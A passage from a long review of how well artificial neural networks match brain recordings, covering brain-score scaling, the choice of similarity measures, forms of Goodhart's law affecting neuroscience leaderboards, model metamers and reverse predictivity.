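neural score = 0.48 − 0.55 × C^(−0.16)

The neural score levels off at 0.48, and each tenfold increase in computation closes 31% of the remaining gap to that level. The behavioural curve approaches a perfect score of 1, but each tenfold increase closes only 13% of the gap. By this formula, a behavioural score of 0.9 would take something like 10³² operations, far more than anyone has used to train a network. That figure is very rough, because a small change in the exponent changes it a lot, and Gokce and Schrimpf warn that the curves may not hold outside the range they tested.

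Adding pictures raised the scores more than enlarging the networks did. With ten times the computation, the best combination was about five times as many pictures and a network twice the size. Extra training improved the behaviour scores most, then the IT scores, and the V1 scores least.

The study also revised earlier conclusions. CORnet-S's recurrence helped when training pictures were scarce, but the advantage shrank as their number grew. Behavioural scores kept improving with accuracy, although in 2018 that link had seemed to weaken among the best networks. Neural scores still plateaued, even when the networks learned without labels. Training tricks, an earlier concern, can't easily explain the plateau because most of the networks shared one training recipe. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023) even reported a decline in scores for IT.

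A plateau could also come from the test. Schrimpf and colleagues had said in 2018 that it was hard to tell whether networks had stopped becoming more brain-like or the data had reached their limits, and the new study used the same V4 and IT recordings. The 600 networks are now public, so other groups can score them on different recordings without retraining them.

### Pictures and sentences that models choose

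Models that predict neural responses can also help researchers design images. In 2019 Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and DiCarlo used a network to design pictures for particular sites in monkeys' V4. Starting with a fitted encoding model, a program adjusted a picture's pixels step by step to raise the response the model predicted for one site. The experimenters then showed the finished picture to the monkey. At many sites, these pictures produced stronger responses than natural pictures do. Kubilius and colleagues saw this as a possible route to brain–machine interfaces that need no surgery.

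This is a harder test than predicting responses to more pictures of the usual kind. The program searches for pictures on which the model makes extreme predictions, so it tends to find any errors the model has. A model that worked only for grey objects on random backgrounds would probably fail.

The 2021 language study had proposed something similar with sentences, and one of its co-authors, Greta Tuckute, carried it out with colleagues in 2024. They fitted a model based on GPT to people's fMRI responses to 1,000 sentences, then used it to find new sentences that should produce especially strong or weak activity in the brain's language areas. The sentences worked as predicted in people whose recordings had not been used to fit the model. The model also helped the researchers learn that the response depended a lot on how surprising and how well-formed a sentence was, which the model's score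 alone would not have shown.

Controlling neurons may also help researchers distinguish models that a leaderboard can't separate. In an August 2026 preprint cited in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), Prince, Wang and colleagues report that such control distinguishes the top models of visual cortex from one another.

### New questions for the same data

In 2026 researchers were still using shared recordings to answer questions that the original experimenters hadn't asked. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) studied how much a network could learn from what a small child sees. They trained one on 868 hours of video from cameras worn by 34 children. They gave it one full frame and a tenth of another from a fraction of a second later, and it had to fill in the rest of the second frame.

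To see whether the result resembled a brain, they used two public datasets, the human fMRI responses to photographs behind the 2023 Algonauts contest and a set of recordings from monkeys. During training, the network's match to V1 approached its ceiling early, and its match to later visual areas improved more gradually. Switching from ordinary training videos to children's videos lowered its scores for the later areas by about 2%, compared with 10% for V-JEPA 2, the video network that TRIBE uses. They used the brain scores as one piece of evidence in an argument about learning, so the network's rank hardly matters.

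MIT described another such use in July 2026. Lynn Sörensen, DiCarlo and Kar trained monkeys and a network with a brain-like design to identify the same objects. As the network improved, it reorganised in ways that closely paralleled the changes in the animals' brains.

### What needed a public ranking

Most of this work could have happened without a public table. The 2018 finding required many networks and one set of tests, but the researchers collected the networks themselves. The CORnet-S team needed a score to aim at, which it could have computed in private. VOneNet, the training on IT recordings and the scaling study relied mainly on data, scoring code and earlier networks. Schrimpf or DiCarlo, and often both, worked on nearly all of these projects, so the teams hardly needed a website for access.

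The language study is the best natural comparison because it had no leaderboard. By the time it came out, other groups had posted results that broadly replicated its main finding. This suggests that open data, code and models can be enough for researchers to build on one another's work.

In his doctoral thesis, *Advancing System Models of Brain Processing via Integrative Benchmarking*, Schrimpf (2022) also credits the benchmarks with revealing relationships, such as the 70% mark, and with helping his team develop networks, including some that need only a fraction of the usual training. All of this supports shared benchmarks, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from having them and how much from publishing everyone's rank.

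A ranking seems to have helped people outside the laboratory. The Brain-Score competition gave Berrios and Deza a reason to train their vision transformer, though they might have done so anyway, and its private tests made their result easier to believe. The Algonauts rule on releasing code also helped others retrain and improve on the top entries. A journal could impose the same rule, though it would have no prize to offer in return.

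Researchers also use the Brain-Score table to choose networks for other experiments. *Extreme Image Transformations Affect Humans and Machines Differently* (2022) compared people and networks on scrambled pictures, using ResNet-101 for its high average on Brain-Score and a version of VOneNet partly for its V1 score. Choosing networks this way saves work, but it also carries any flaw in the ranking into studies that never examine how the scores are produced.

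Contests seem to attract more people than permanent leaderboards do, judging by the number of entries. The data that Ahlert and colleagues used in 2024 covered only about 10% more models than Brain-Score had listed at the end of its 2022 competition. In November 2026, the permanent leaderboard for the 2025 Algonauts films had about a tenth as many entries as the contest had teams. Neither comparison is exact, since Ahlert and colleagues may not have had every model and the two Algonauts counts may not cover the same thing. Still, deadlines and prizes probably account for much of the participation that people credit to leaderboards.

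## Why very different networks get nearly the same score

Good networks often get nearly the same brain score. Storrs and colleagues compared nine networks that label photographs, using fMRI recordings from 24 people looking at 62 pictures. The networks had 8 to 201 layers and 1.2 million to 138 million weights, and the worst made about four times as many mistakes on ImageNet as the best. But after the researchers reweighted each network's features to fit the recordings, no two networks differed in their match to human IT by more than people differ from one another.

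Before the reweighting, 8 of the 36 possible pairs of networks differed by more than that. The reweighting more than doubled the networks' match to IT, but it also removed most of the gaps between them. With only 62 pictures and noisy scans, people seem to vary a lot, so two networks have to be far apart to count as different, and the test could have missed real differences.

Larger comparisons found much the same. *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation* (Conwell, Prince and colleagues, 2024) tested 224 models and found that many predicted brain responses about equally well, although their activations clearly differed. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) tested 47 networks on fMRI from ten people watching three-second clips. In V4, linear fits from V-JEPA 2 and from a version of CLIP each explained 24%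 of the variance, even though V-JEPA 2 learned from video without labels and CLIP learned to match 400 million pictures with their captions.

The scores do separate good networks from poor ones. Höfling and colleagues included 26 networks trained only on indoor scenes, for tasks such as judging depth, and the best of these explained 11% of the variance in V4. Trained networks also generally beat untrained ones. But the good networks get similar scores, and there is evidence for two explanations: the networks really have become alike, or the scoring method hides their differences.

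### What fitted weights can hide

Suppose a recording site responds to stripes. Let v be the strength of the vertical stripes in a picture and h the strength of the horizontal ones, and let the site's response be 2v + h. Here are three networks with two units each:

| Network | First unit | Second unit | Weights that reproduce the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | v | h | 2 and 1 |
| B | 10v | 0.1h | 0.2 and 10 |
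| C | v + h | v − h | 1.5 and 0.5 |

All three get a perfect score for linear predictivity, even though network B barely responds to horizontal stripes. In network A, a picture with only vertical stripes (v = 1, h = 0) is at a distance of 1 from a picture with both kinds (v = 1, h = 1) and also 1 from a blank picture. In network B, those distances are 0.1 and 10. RSA would detect this difference, but a linear fit removes it.

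Only a network with no trace of v or h would fail the linear test. Most networks trained on large collections of photographs pass because they can detect stripes, textures and parts of objects, and the fit can use thousands of units in each layer. Conwell and colleagues likewise suggest that the standard methods for linking models to brains may be too flexible.

Whether this is a fault depends on what the researcher wants to know. Storrs and colleagues give two examples. Researchers asking whether visual experience explains the mix of features in the brain should compare networks before any fitting, because they are testing the mix itself. They can fit the weights first if they only want to know how complex a brain area's features are.

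A flexible final step can also make up for unrealistic processing before it. In *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) examined a leading model of mouse visual cortex that had learned directly from recordings. The model's output neurons vary smoothly in what they respond to, as neurons in mouse V1 do, but the units just before the output fall into separate clusters whose members respond almost identically. The model fits each mouse by combining many of these specialised responses, so its accuracy is weak evidence that the earlier stages work like a mouse's brain.

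### A formula for the score

Network B needs a weight of 10 to recover the horizontal stripes. With unlimited, noise-free data this wouldn't matter, but fitting methods usually discourage large weights so that they don't fit noise. Ridge regression, for example, looks for the weights that minimise

sum of squared errors + α × sum of squared weights

where α sets the size of the penalty. The weight on horizontal stripes costs network B 100α and network A only α. Weak features are therefore harder to use, especially when there are few pictures to learn from.

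Canatar, Feather and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment*, turned this into a formula for the score. They break a layer's activations down into patterns across the pictures. One pattern might be high for animals and low for vehicles, for instance. Each pattern has a strength, λ, which says how much the activations vary along it. It also has a share, W, which is the part of the brain's response that follows the same pattern. The shares add up to 1. If the researcher fits the weights on p pictures, the fraction of the brain's response that the fit gets wrong is

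E = Σ WᵢEᵢ, where Eᵢ = [κ² / (1 − γ)] × 1 / (pλᵢ + κ)²

The numbers κ and γ depend only on the strengths, on p and on α. Eᵢ gets smaller as pλᵢ grows, so strong patterns can be fitted with a few pictures, but weak ones take many more. A network scores well if the patterns that make up most of the brain's response are also strong in the network.

Two networks can reach the same total in different ways. This made-up example has only two patterns:

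| | Network M | Network N |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the response, strong pattern | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Fraction the fit gets wrong, strong pattern | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Share of the response, weak pattern | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Fraction the fit gets wrong, weak pattern | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| Total error | 0.275 | 0.275 |

Network M captures the strong pattern almost completely and misses most of the weak one. Network N does moderately well on both. To tell such cases apart, Canatar and colleagues square the total error and divide it by the sum of each pattern's squared error. The result is roughly the number of patterns the error is spread across, and it is 1.66 for M and 1.86 for N.

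The researchers tested the formula on 516 layers from 32 networks, using monkey recordings that included the V4 and IT data of Majaj and colleagues. The predicted errors accounted for 97% of the variation in the measured ones for V4 and IT, and 90% for V1 and V2, where there were only 135 pictures. Their ridge regression ranked the networks much as Brain-Score's partial least squares does. Layers with the same total error spread it differently over their patterns, though the researchers had expected more variety.

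Canatar and colleagues also used the formula to separate two effects of training. They combined the strengths from a trained ResNet-50 with the shares from an untrained copy, calculated the error for IT, and then did the reverse. The trained network's shares gave a lower error with either set of strengths. Training therefore improved the score mainly by lining up the network's patterns with the brain's responses.

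In another comparison, a network trained to resist adversarial attacks predicted V2, V4 and IT about as well as an ordinary one, but fewer patterns accounted for its error.

According to the formula, the ranking of networks may depend on how many pictures the experimenters used. With few pictures, weak patterns contribute almost nothing, so a network that relies on them could overtake others with more pictures. The theory assumes that the brain responds to a picture the same way every time, and the researchers had only one dataset each for V2, V4 and IT.

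### The dispute over dimensionality

A simpler explanation is that some networks just give the fit more to work with. Researchers measure this with effective dimensionality:

d = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

Three equally strong patterns give an effective dimensionality of d = 3. Strengths of 8, 1 and 1 give 100/66, or about 1.5, because one pattern dominates. In 2022 Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner reported that networks with higher effective dimensionality tended to predict visual cortex better. If this held generally, it would be a problem for brain scores, because a network could score well by having many different features, whatever they were. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in a 2024 position paper that maximising regression scores may not identify good models of the brain.

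Canatar and colleagues found that effective dimensionality was not well correlated with prediction error in their data. This can happen because, in their formula, dimensionality depends only on the strengths, while the error also depends on the shares. Two networks with identical strengths will get different scores if the strong patterns match the brain's responses in only one of them.

Both findings could be true of their own data. Among networks that line up with the brain about equally well, those with more dimensions might still predict better. But I think the formula and the untrained ResNet-50 experiment give good reason to doubt that dimensionality alone produces high scores. Schaeffer and colleagues' broader worry remains, because a network can line up with the brain's responses to one set of pictures and still compute them quite differently.

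### What good networks have in common

The scores might also be close because the networks have learned much the same things. In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) examined hundreds of thousands of dimensions from networks with different designs, tasks and training data. The networks shared a set of dimensions, and these matched human fMRI best. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of its most widely shared dimensions had little effect on its similarity to the brain.

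Storrs and colleagues had seen something similar in one of their networks, whose match to IT stopped improving after about 50 of a possible 3,000 dimensions. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* also cites evidence that the structure vision networks share is closer to human visual cortex than the structure unique to each network.

If a few shared dimensions produce most of the score, then similar scores are partly correct, because the networks do have something in common with each other and with the brain. But the score then depends very little on the features that differ between networks, and a researcher would need to test those features to choose between them.

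Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, examined which parts of the brain's response each network predicts. They used fMRI from eight people who had seen the same 515 pictures several times. For each person, they found the dimensions of the response that were reproducible across repeated showings. The top three carried 89% of the weight on average. They then measured how much of each dimension they could recover from a network or from another person's brain. They recovered 96% of the leading dimension from another person's brain, and 87% of the first ten combined.

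In some cases a trained network and an untrained one predicted the responses with about the same accuracy but recovered different dimensions. These results come from areas between V1 and V4, where untrained networks tend to do fairly well anyway, and the study didn't include IT.

### When the measure changes the result

Networks that look alike on one measure may look different on another. Ansh Soni and colleagues found in 2024 that the choice of similarity measure profoundly affects conclusions about networks and brains. This fits the low agreement Ahlert and colleagues found among Brain-Score's benchmarks.

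*From sound to source*, a study of how people and models recognise everyday sounds, compared models of hearing with fMRI recordings from auditory cortex. With regression, every trained model predicted the recordings better than the baseline models did. With RSA, only one trained model was more similar to the brain than a standard baseline. The regression results alone would suggest that training on sounds reliably makes a model more like auditory cortex, while the RSA results suggest that it rarely does.

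RSA is biased toward the features a network represents most strongly, which aren't always the most important ones. *Representation Biases* describes how networks represent some features much more strongly than others, depending on things like how complex or common the features are.

When the differences between networks are small, software details can also reorder them. In *Cross-Species RSA Reveals Conserved Early Visual Alignment but Divergent Higher-Area Rankings*, Leutenegger (2026) compared monkey recordings with five versions of a small network, four trained with different learning rules and one untrained. According to a correction in August 2026, the software had left two of the versions in training mode during the test. In a partial re-run with the error fixed, the V1 score of one of these two fell from 0.210 to 0.178, level with the untrained network, and the order changed in V4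 and IT. Leutenegger now advises against using any of the V4 and IT rankings.

### Sentence length, position and leaky tests

Brain recordings from language studies contain regularities that almost any model can pick up. This may explain why an untrained GPT-2 scored so well in the 2021 language study. In 2024 Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues re-examined the fMRI data from people reading short passages. They found that the untrained model predicted nothing beyond what could be predicted from a sentence's length and its position in the passage, both of which any network that processes words in order will encode.

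They also criticised how earlier studies had divided the data. Suppose a passage has four sentences, and the scanner's signal is slightly high throughout. If a researcher assigns sentences to the fitting and test sets at random, three from this passage may go into the fitting set and one into the test set. Information about the test set has then in effect leaked into the fit, so a feature that only records which passage each sentence came from will predict the response to the fourth sentence quite well.

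Feghhi and colleagues built a feature of this kind, with no linguistic content, and it outperformed the language models when the data were split at random. Holding out whole passages fixes this problem. When they did so, sentence length, sentence position and the meanings of individual words accounted for most of what the trained GPT-2 predicted. Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues argued more broadly in 2025 that fragile methods and overlooked confounds had exaggerated the match between language models and brains.

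The monkey recordings behind Brain-Score are probably less exposed to this kind of leak, because the pictures were shown in random order and repeated many times, which would spread a slow drift about equally over them.

*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) set much stricter conditions. A language model's features had to predict brain recordings better than simple features such as timing, and better than deliberately broken features. Some of the broken features were random numbers, and others were the model's real features shifted in time so that they no longer lined up with the words. If shifted features predict the recordings just as well, the model's score can't depend on what the words meant.

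None of the 414 comparisons passed. In 196 of them the model beat the simple features, but a broken version of the model always did at least as well. Jia also showed that the procedure could find real effects. The procedure detected a signal Jia had planted in simulated data, and in one dataset it correctly matched brain recordings from different sessions.

However, only 35 of the 414 comparisons had a positive correlation between predicted and actual responses. In most cases the language models failed to predict the recordings at all, which is unusual in this field and may reflect a problem with these particular features and fits. A single dataset also supplied 378 of the comparisons, and Jia acknowledges that there was little independent data for the final decisions. The study is more useful as an example of how to test a high score than as evidence that high scores elsewhere are meaningless.

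### Another brain as the standard

*Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, by Jenelle Feather and colleagues, proposes a test that a model passes if it resembles a brain as closely as another brain does, under the same measure.

Höfling and colleagues applied this standard to 19 visual areas, using 50 pairs drawn from their ten people. By linear predictivity, the best networks matched or beat the other brain in almost every area, so the test could no longer rank them. By RSA, the networks fell well short of the other brain in most areas. For example, one version of V-JEPA 2 reached 86% of the brain-to-brain score in V6, an area in the upper part of the visual system, but 57% in V1 and 30% in an area that responds to faces.

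As with TRIBE v2, a network can predict a person's recorded brain responses better than another person's recording does, partly because the network's predictions contain no measurement noise. Suppose two people's brains respond identically to every picture, but each recording has a reliability of 0.6. The two recordings will correlate at √0.6 × √0.6 = 0.6. A network whose true correlation with the brain is 0.8 will score 0.8 × √0.6 = 0.62, which is higher than the second person's score even though the network is a worse match.

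Höfling and colleagues therefore also compared each person with the average of the other nine. Averaging reduces the noise and gives a much higher standard, which they suggest may be a more meaningful target. But as Maier and colleagues showed, a group average loses whatever is particular to each person, so it can also set the standard too low.

The test requires recordings of several subjects responding to the same stimuli, so it can't be done reliably with Brain-Score's two original monkeys. Passing also doesn't mean much when the scores are low. If a network and another person's brain each predict 17% of the variance in V1, they may be predicting different parts of that variance.

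### Mapping in both directions

The NeuroAI Turing Test doesn't settle which mapping to use. In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) argue for basing that choice on comparisons between animals. They look for the strictest set of mappings that still predicts one animal's responses from another's as accurately as possible, then use the same set to compare networks with animals.

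A stricter mapping isn't always better at telling things apart. For each set of responses, Thobani and colleagues compute

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here *a* is its average difference from the same brain area in other subjects, and *b* is its average difference from other areas. A good mapping makes *a* small and *b* large. If *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.8, *s* is 0.75. A mapping that pairs up individual neurons might make all areas look different, even the same area in two subjects. If *a* were 0.7 and *b* were 0.9, *s* would drop to 0.22. In their tests, this strict matching did worse than ridge regression on both mice and people.

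Thobani and colleagues first studied copies of one network that differed only in their random starting point and the order of their training pictures. A linear map from one copy to another worked only moderately well in the middle layers, because the final step in each unit squashes negative totals towards zero. Before that step, the copies were almost linearly related. The researchers therefore built a mapping that undoes the squashing, applies a linear fit and squashes the result again. This mapping predicted one copy from another much better than the linear map did, and also distinguished layers better.

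An approximate version of this mapping again beat linear regression on recordings from 31 mice. On human fMRI, it made no noticeable difference, perhaps because each measurement averages over so many neurons. Ordinary ridge regression did best on the fMRI data.

The larger change is to fit in both directions. If one person's brain can predict another's, the reverse should be true too, so Thobani and colleagues require the network to predict the brain and the brain to predict the network (others call this test reverse predictivity). Suppose we add a third unit to network A in the stripes example that responds to something the brain doesn't respond to. The network still predicts the brain perfectly, because the fit gives the extra unit a weight of zero. But the brain can't predict the extra unit, so the brain-to-network score drops.

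Researchers had built a network called TDANN to try to copy the layout of visual cortex. Its units have positions, and its training takes account of how they are arranged. One-way regression, which predicts the brain from the network, hardly distinguished TDANN from networks without a layout, but predicting the network from the brain separated them clearly and favoured versions of TDANN with a moderate emphasis on layout. Those versions had already done best at reproducing the layout of real visual cortex, so two kinds of evidence now support them.

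Finding the right mapping requires recordings of many subjects responding to many stimuli. Thobani and colleagues had 118 stimuli for the mice and could compare only a few standard types of mapping. In the reverse fit, electrode recordings may also fail to predict some of a network's units just because the electrodes missed the corresponding neurons. The researchers list this as something they still have to investigate.

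### Patterns across brain areas

Höfling and colleagues suggest a way to distinguish between networks that tie on the ordinary score. One person's V1 is most similar to another person's V1, a little less similar to their V2 and less similar still to more distant areas. These similarities make up V1's alignment pattern, and a network layer proposed as a model of V1 should have a similar pattern.

For example, suppose one person's V1 has similarities of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.2 to V1, V4 and the motion area MT in other people. Two networks both score 0.6 on V1:

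| | V1 | V4 | MT | Correlation with the person's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person's V1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | |
| First network | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.00 |
| Second network | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.37 |

The second network resembles MT even more than it resembles V1. It may be useful for predicting V1, but it is a poor model of what makes V1 different from other areas.

In the real data, each pattern had 19 numbers, one for each area. The patterns were very consistent from person to person. For six areas, including V1, V2 and V3, they also matched the physical connections between areas, as measured in scans of 1,065 other people, better than chance. This suggests the patterns reflect something about how the visual system is organised.

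None of the networks matched people as well as people matched each other. The V-JEPA 2 networks had the highest ordinary scores overall, but their patterns were unlike the brain's in most areas. Höfling and colleagues then kept only the networks that were about as good as the best one on both tests. This left far fewer candidates for most areas and ruled out V-JEPA 2 in most of them.

A network counted as tied with the leader if its average score fell within the leader's 95% confidence interval, estimated by resampling the ten participants. The intervals are wide because there are so few participants, so some of the ties on the ordinary score might disappear with more.

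The correlation between patterns also ignores how large the differences between areas are. In the example above, a network with similarities of 0.60, 0.575 and 0.56 would get a perfect 1.00, although it barely distinguishes the three areas. This weakens the test in the case that most worried Höfling and colleagues, where a network predicts V1 and higher areas almost equally well. Comparing the sizes of the differences as well as their order would help.

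Alignment patterns also require recordings from many areas in several people. fMRI can supply these, but its resolution is coarse. The electrode recordings of Majaj and colleagues cover only V4 and IT, so each network's pattern would have just two numbers, which can show little beyond which area the network resembles more.

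## How a score can rise without a better account of the brain

Networks with the same brain score can work in quite different ways, so a network's score can rise without the network becoming a better model of the brain. Goodhart's law predicts something like this, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that the law covers. In each, people care about a goal G, such as likeness to the brain, but can observe only a measure M, such as a brain score.

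### Four forms of Goodhart's law

The regressional form needs nothing more than an imprecise measure:

M = G + error

If we pick the network with the highest M, we tend to get one with a high G and a lucky error. When both follow bell curves and the error averages zero, the best estimate of a network's true quality is

average + (M − average) × variance of G / (variance of G + variance of the error)

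Luck accounts for a larger share of a network's lead when the networks' true scores are closer together. Suppose the networks average 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.02 in their true scores and 0.01 in the error. Then 80% of a network's lead over the average is likely to be real, so a network that scores 0.55 probably has a true score of about 0.54. If a group of good networks has the same average and error, but a standard deviation of only 0.005 in its true scores, that share drops to 20%, and a network that scores 0.52 probably has a true score of about 0.504.

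*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that this may not belong under Goodhart's law, since every imperfect measure has some error and nothing unexpected has gone wrong. When G and the error both follow bell curves, the top scorer is still the best bet. But *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if very large errors are common enough compared with very large values of G, a higher M goes with a lower G among the top scorers. The proof assumes values without an upper limit, so it doesn't apply directly to brain scores. Still, a ranking could go wrong in a similar way if a few entries had accidentally been trained on the test recordings, because those entries might come first however poorly they modeled the brain.

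The extremal form of Goodhart's law arises when a metric tracks the goal over the usual range but not beyond it. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. ImageNet accuracy is a likely case in neuroscience, since it stopped tracking brain scores once models passed about 70% accuracy.

In the causal form, somebody acts on the measure or on something that feeds into it. A teacher who drills exam technique raises marks on two different tests, which makes the marks a worse guide to what else the students know. Training a network on IT recordings is a similar intervention, but it doesn't have to go wrong. The network that Dapello and colleagues trained this way also improved on tests it hadn't been trained for.

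In the adversarial form of Goodhart's law, the person being measured has a different aim from the person who set the measure. A leaderboard's organisers want good models, but an entrant may mainly want to come first. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the possibly invented story of colonial officials in India who paid for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras for the reward. Brain-Score's 2024 contest for difficult benchmarks created a similar incentive to submit noisy recordings.

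### Changing the score and keeping the answers

A network has far more weights than its task requires, so many settings of the weights produce nearly the same outputs. For example, a unit that has no effect on the final layer can respond to anything without changing the network's labels. But someone fitting the network's units to brain data can still give that unit a large weight in the fit. If the unit happens to respond like a neuron in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, the brain score goes up while the labels stay the same.

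Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the Solution Space of Neural Networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, searched for such settings on purpose. They start with a trained network and measure how far a changed copy's outputs have drifted from the original's on a fixed set of pictures:

L = ½ × average of ‖new outputs − original outputs‖²

L is zero at the original weights and can't go lower. For a small change δ in the weights, it is therefore approximately

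L ≈ ½ δᵀHδ

where H, the Hessian, describes how steeply L curves in each direction. In a trained network L climbs steeply in a few directions and hardly at all in most. The method takes a small step in the flat directions, corrects the outputs with a few steps of ordinary training, and repeats. It recalculates H when the flat directions have changed too much.

To steer the network, the researchers worked out which change in the weights would raise or lower a chosen score fastest, then kept mainly the part of that change that lay in flat directions. Brain-Score's own formula uses an iterative fit that is awkward to differentiate, so they steered by a simpler score. To compute it, they compressed a layer's activations to 64 numbers, fitted ridge regression on half of the steering pictures and correlated its predictions with the recordings on the other half. They then measured the result with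 Brain-Score's standard IT benchmark, which uses the 168 sites of Majaj and colleagues.

They did this with two networks. One was the vision transformer at the top of Brain-Score's neural ranking, which has 86 million weights, and the other was a smaller network that scored lowest of the seven architectures they compared.

| Comparison | Lowest IT score | Highest IT score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
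| Top network, data used for steering | 0.618 | 0.719 | 0.101 |
| Top network, unseen sites and pictures | | | 0.039 |
| Smaller network, held-out pictures | 0.546 | 0.627 | 0.081 |
| Seven different architectures | | | 0.075 |

The steered copies chose the same label as the original on at least 94% of pictures. Their scores for V1, V2 and V4 barely changed, so the steering affected little besides the match to IT. On the steering data, steering could change one network's IT score by more than the difference between the highest and lowest scores among seven architectures.

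On unseen data, about 60% of the top network's range disappeared, so most of the change was specific to the original sites and pictures. The remaining 0.039 is about half the gap between architectures, and it probably reflects a real change in how well the network matches IT, at least for pictures in this style. The range also runs from a copy the researchers deliberately made worse to one they made better, so an entrant would benefit only from the upper part.

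Huang and colleagues conclude that a network's score depends partly on which of many equivalent solutions its training happened to reach. This weakens any argument that one architecture is more brain-like than another because it scores a few hundredths higher. It also shows how far a score could be distorted, though it is no evidence that any entrant has done this. An entrant who used the public recordings to steer a network toward a higher score would gain on the private ones only as far as the improvement carried over.

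### When better recognition stops helping

A network can become more accurate at recognizing objects without becoming more like the brain. Drew Linsley, Ivan Rodriguez and colleagues reported in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023) that more accurate networks had become worse at predicting activity in the inferior temporal cortex (IT). They first saw this in the Brain-Score website's scores for 104 networks on three IT datasets.

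Linsley and colleagues then tested 135 networks on recordings from face-selective parts of IT in two monkeys. Each monkey had seen only 14 pictures, but the earlier experimenters had shown each picture at 256 positions for one monkey and 49 for the other. The recordings therefore show which parts of a picture the neurons responded to. Linsley and colleagues fitted each network in Brain-Score's usual way and tested it on positions within a picture they had left out of the fit.

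The most accurate networks again tended to predict the neurons less well. Training without labels or against adversarial attacks made no difference. This may be because, in the maps, the neurons responded to faces, other objects and things that usually appear with faces, while the best-fitting units of highly accurate networks responded strongly to the background.

The researchers then trained six networks with an extra penalty, which grew when the parts of a picture that most influenced a network's answer differed from the parts people had marked as useful in an online game. These networks predicted IT significantly better than the best of the others in all three sets of recordings. The usual way of reaching high accuracy therefore seems to make networks poor models of IT, since high accuracy doesn't do so by itself.

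Linsley and colleagues found a decline in brain scores, but the 2018 Brain-Score comparison, the scaling study by Gokce and Schrimpf and the fMRI study by Storrs and colleagues showed only a plateau. These results may be compatible. Gokce and Schrimpf trained most of their networks with one recipe, whereas Linsley and colleagues used networks that engineers had published, in which higher accuracy often came with more web data and different training methods. If some of those methods encourage networks to rely on image backgrounds, brain scores could fall as accuracy rises across published networks but not across networks trained the same way.

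The plateau is better established than the decline. The new recordings cover 28 pictures and fewer than a hundred neurons, all from areas chosen for their response to faces. In one of the study's examples, a network with 74.3% accuracy predicted the neurons about as well as one with 84.9%, which is as consistent with a plateau as with a decline. But none of these studies suggests that making today's networks more accurate in the usual way will make them better models of IT.

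### Pictures that only the network confuses

*MAME* defines metamers as physically different inputs that a system treats as equivalent. For instance, a screen shows yellow by mixing red and green light, which the eye can't tell from pure yellow light. Vision scientists learned a good deal about the eye by finding which lights people can't tell apart.

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues applied the idea to networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023). They chose a natural picture and a layer, started from random noise, and adjusted the noise until the layer's activations matched those for the picture. From that layer onwards, the network responded to both pictures in the same way. They then asked people what the new picture showed.

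People often couldn't recognise metamers made from late layers, even though the network gave them the same label as the original picture. The same happened with networks for sound. Other networks often failed to recognise these metamers too, so which inputs a network treats as the same is partly specific to that network. Some changes to the networks, including adversarial training, made the metamers more recognisable but didn't close the gap between people and networks.

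Linear predictivity uses a linear fit from a layer's activations to predict neural responses. If a photograph of a dog and a noise-like pattern are metamers for that layer, their activations match, so every such fit predicts the same IT response to both. Feather and colleagues tested whether people could recognize the images and didn't record neurons, but IT activity is enough to identify objects, so IT is very unlikely to respond identically to the two images.

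Ordinary benchmarks don't contain such pictures, so the failure doesn't lower a network's score. Feather and colleagues found that a network's results on standard brain benchmarks weren't enough to predict how recognisable its metamers were. A metamer test therefore provides information that adding more photographs to a benchmark would not.

### Predicting the network from the brain

In *Reverse Predictivity*, Muzellec and Kar (2025) ran the brain-to-network test on IT, predicting each network unit from recorded neurons. The recordings came from 288 sites in two macaques, according to an earlier conference abstract, *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (2025). *Reverse Predictivity* appeared in Nature Machine Intelligence in March 2026.

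According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), the pictures were 1,320 natural or realistic images of ten kinds of object, such as bears, cars and chairs, and 300 outlines, drawings or other artistic versions of the same objects.

Networks that scored well on the usual test, predicting neurons from network units, explained about 50% of the variance in the neurons. But many of their units could not be predicted from the neurons. This could happen if the electrodes missed the neurons that matched those units. However, Muzellec and Kar found no such asymmetry when they predicted one monkey's neurons from the other's, even though each monkey's electrodes also missed most of its neurons.

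This is a good control, but it doesn't rule out that electrodes favour certain kinds of neuron in every monkey, which would make two monkeys look alike and leave some network units without a recorded match. However, Muzellec and Kar also found that the units that could be predicted from the brain recordings predicted behaviour better than the rest. We wouldn't expect this difference if the other units were just as brain-like and only lacked a recorded match.

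A reverse score is open to Goodhart's law as well. Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, raised it without using any neural data in training. They ranked the patterns in a layer's activations by strength and assumed that the strength of the i-th pattern falls off roughly as

λᵢ ∝ i^(−α)

With a larger α, a few strong patterns account for more of the variation. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 without labels and penalized it for deviating from a chosen α. At the highest values of α, IT neurons could explain 29% of the variance in the network's units, up from 12%.

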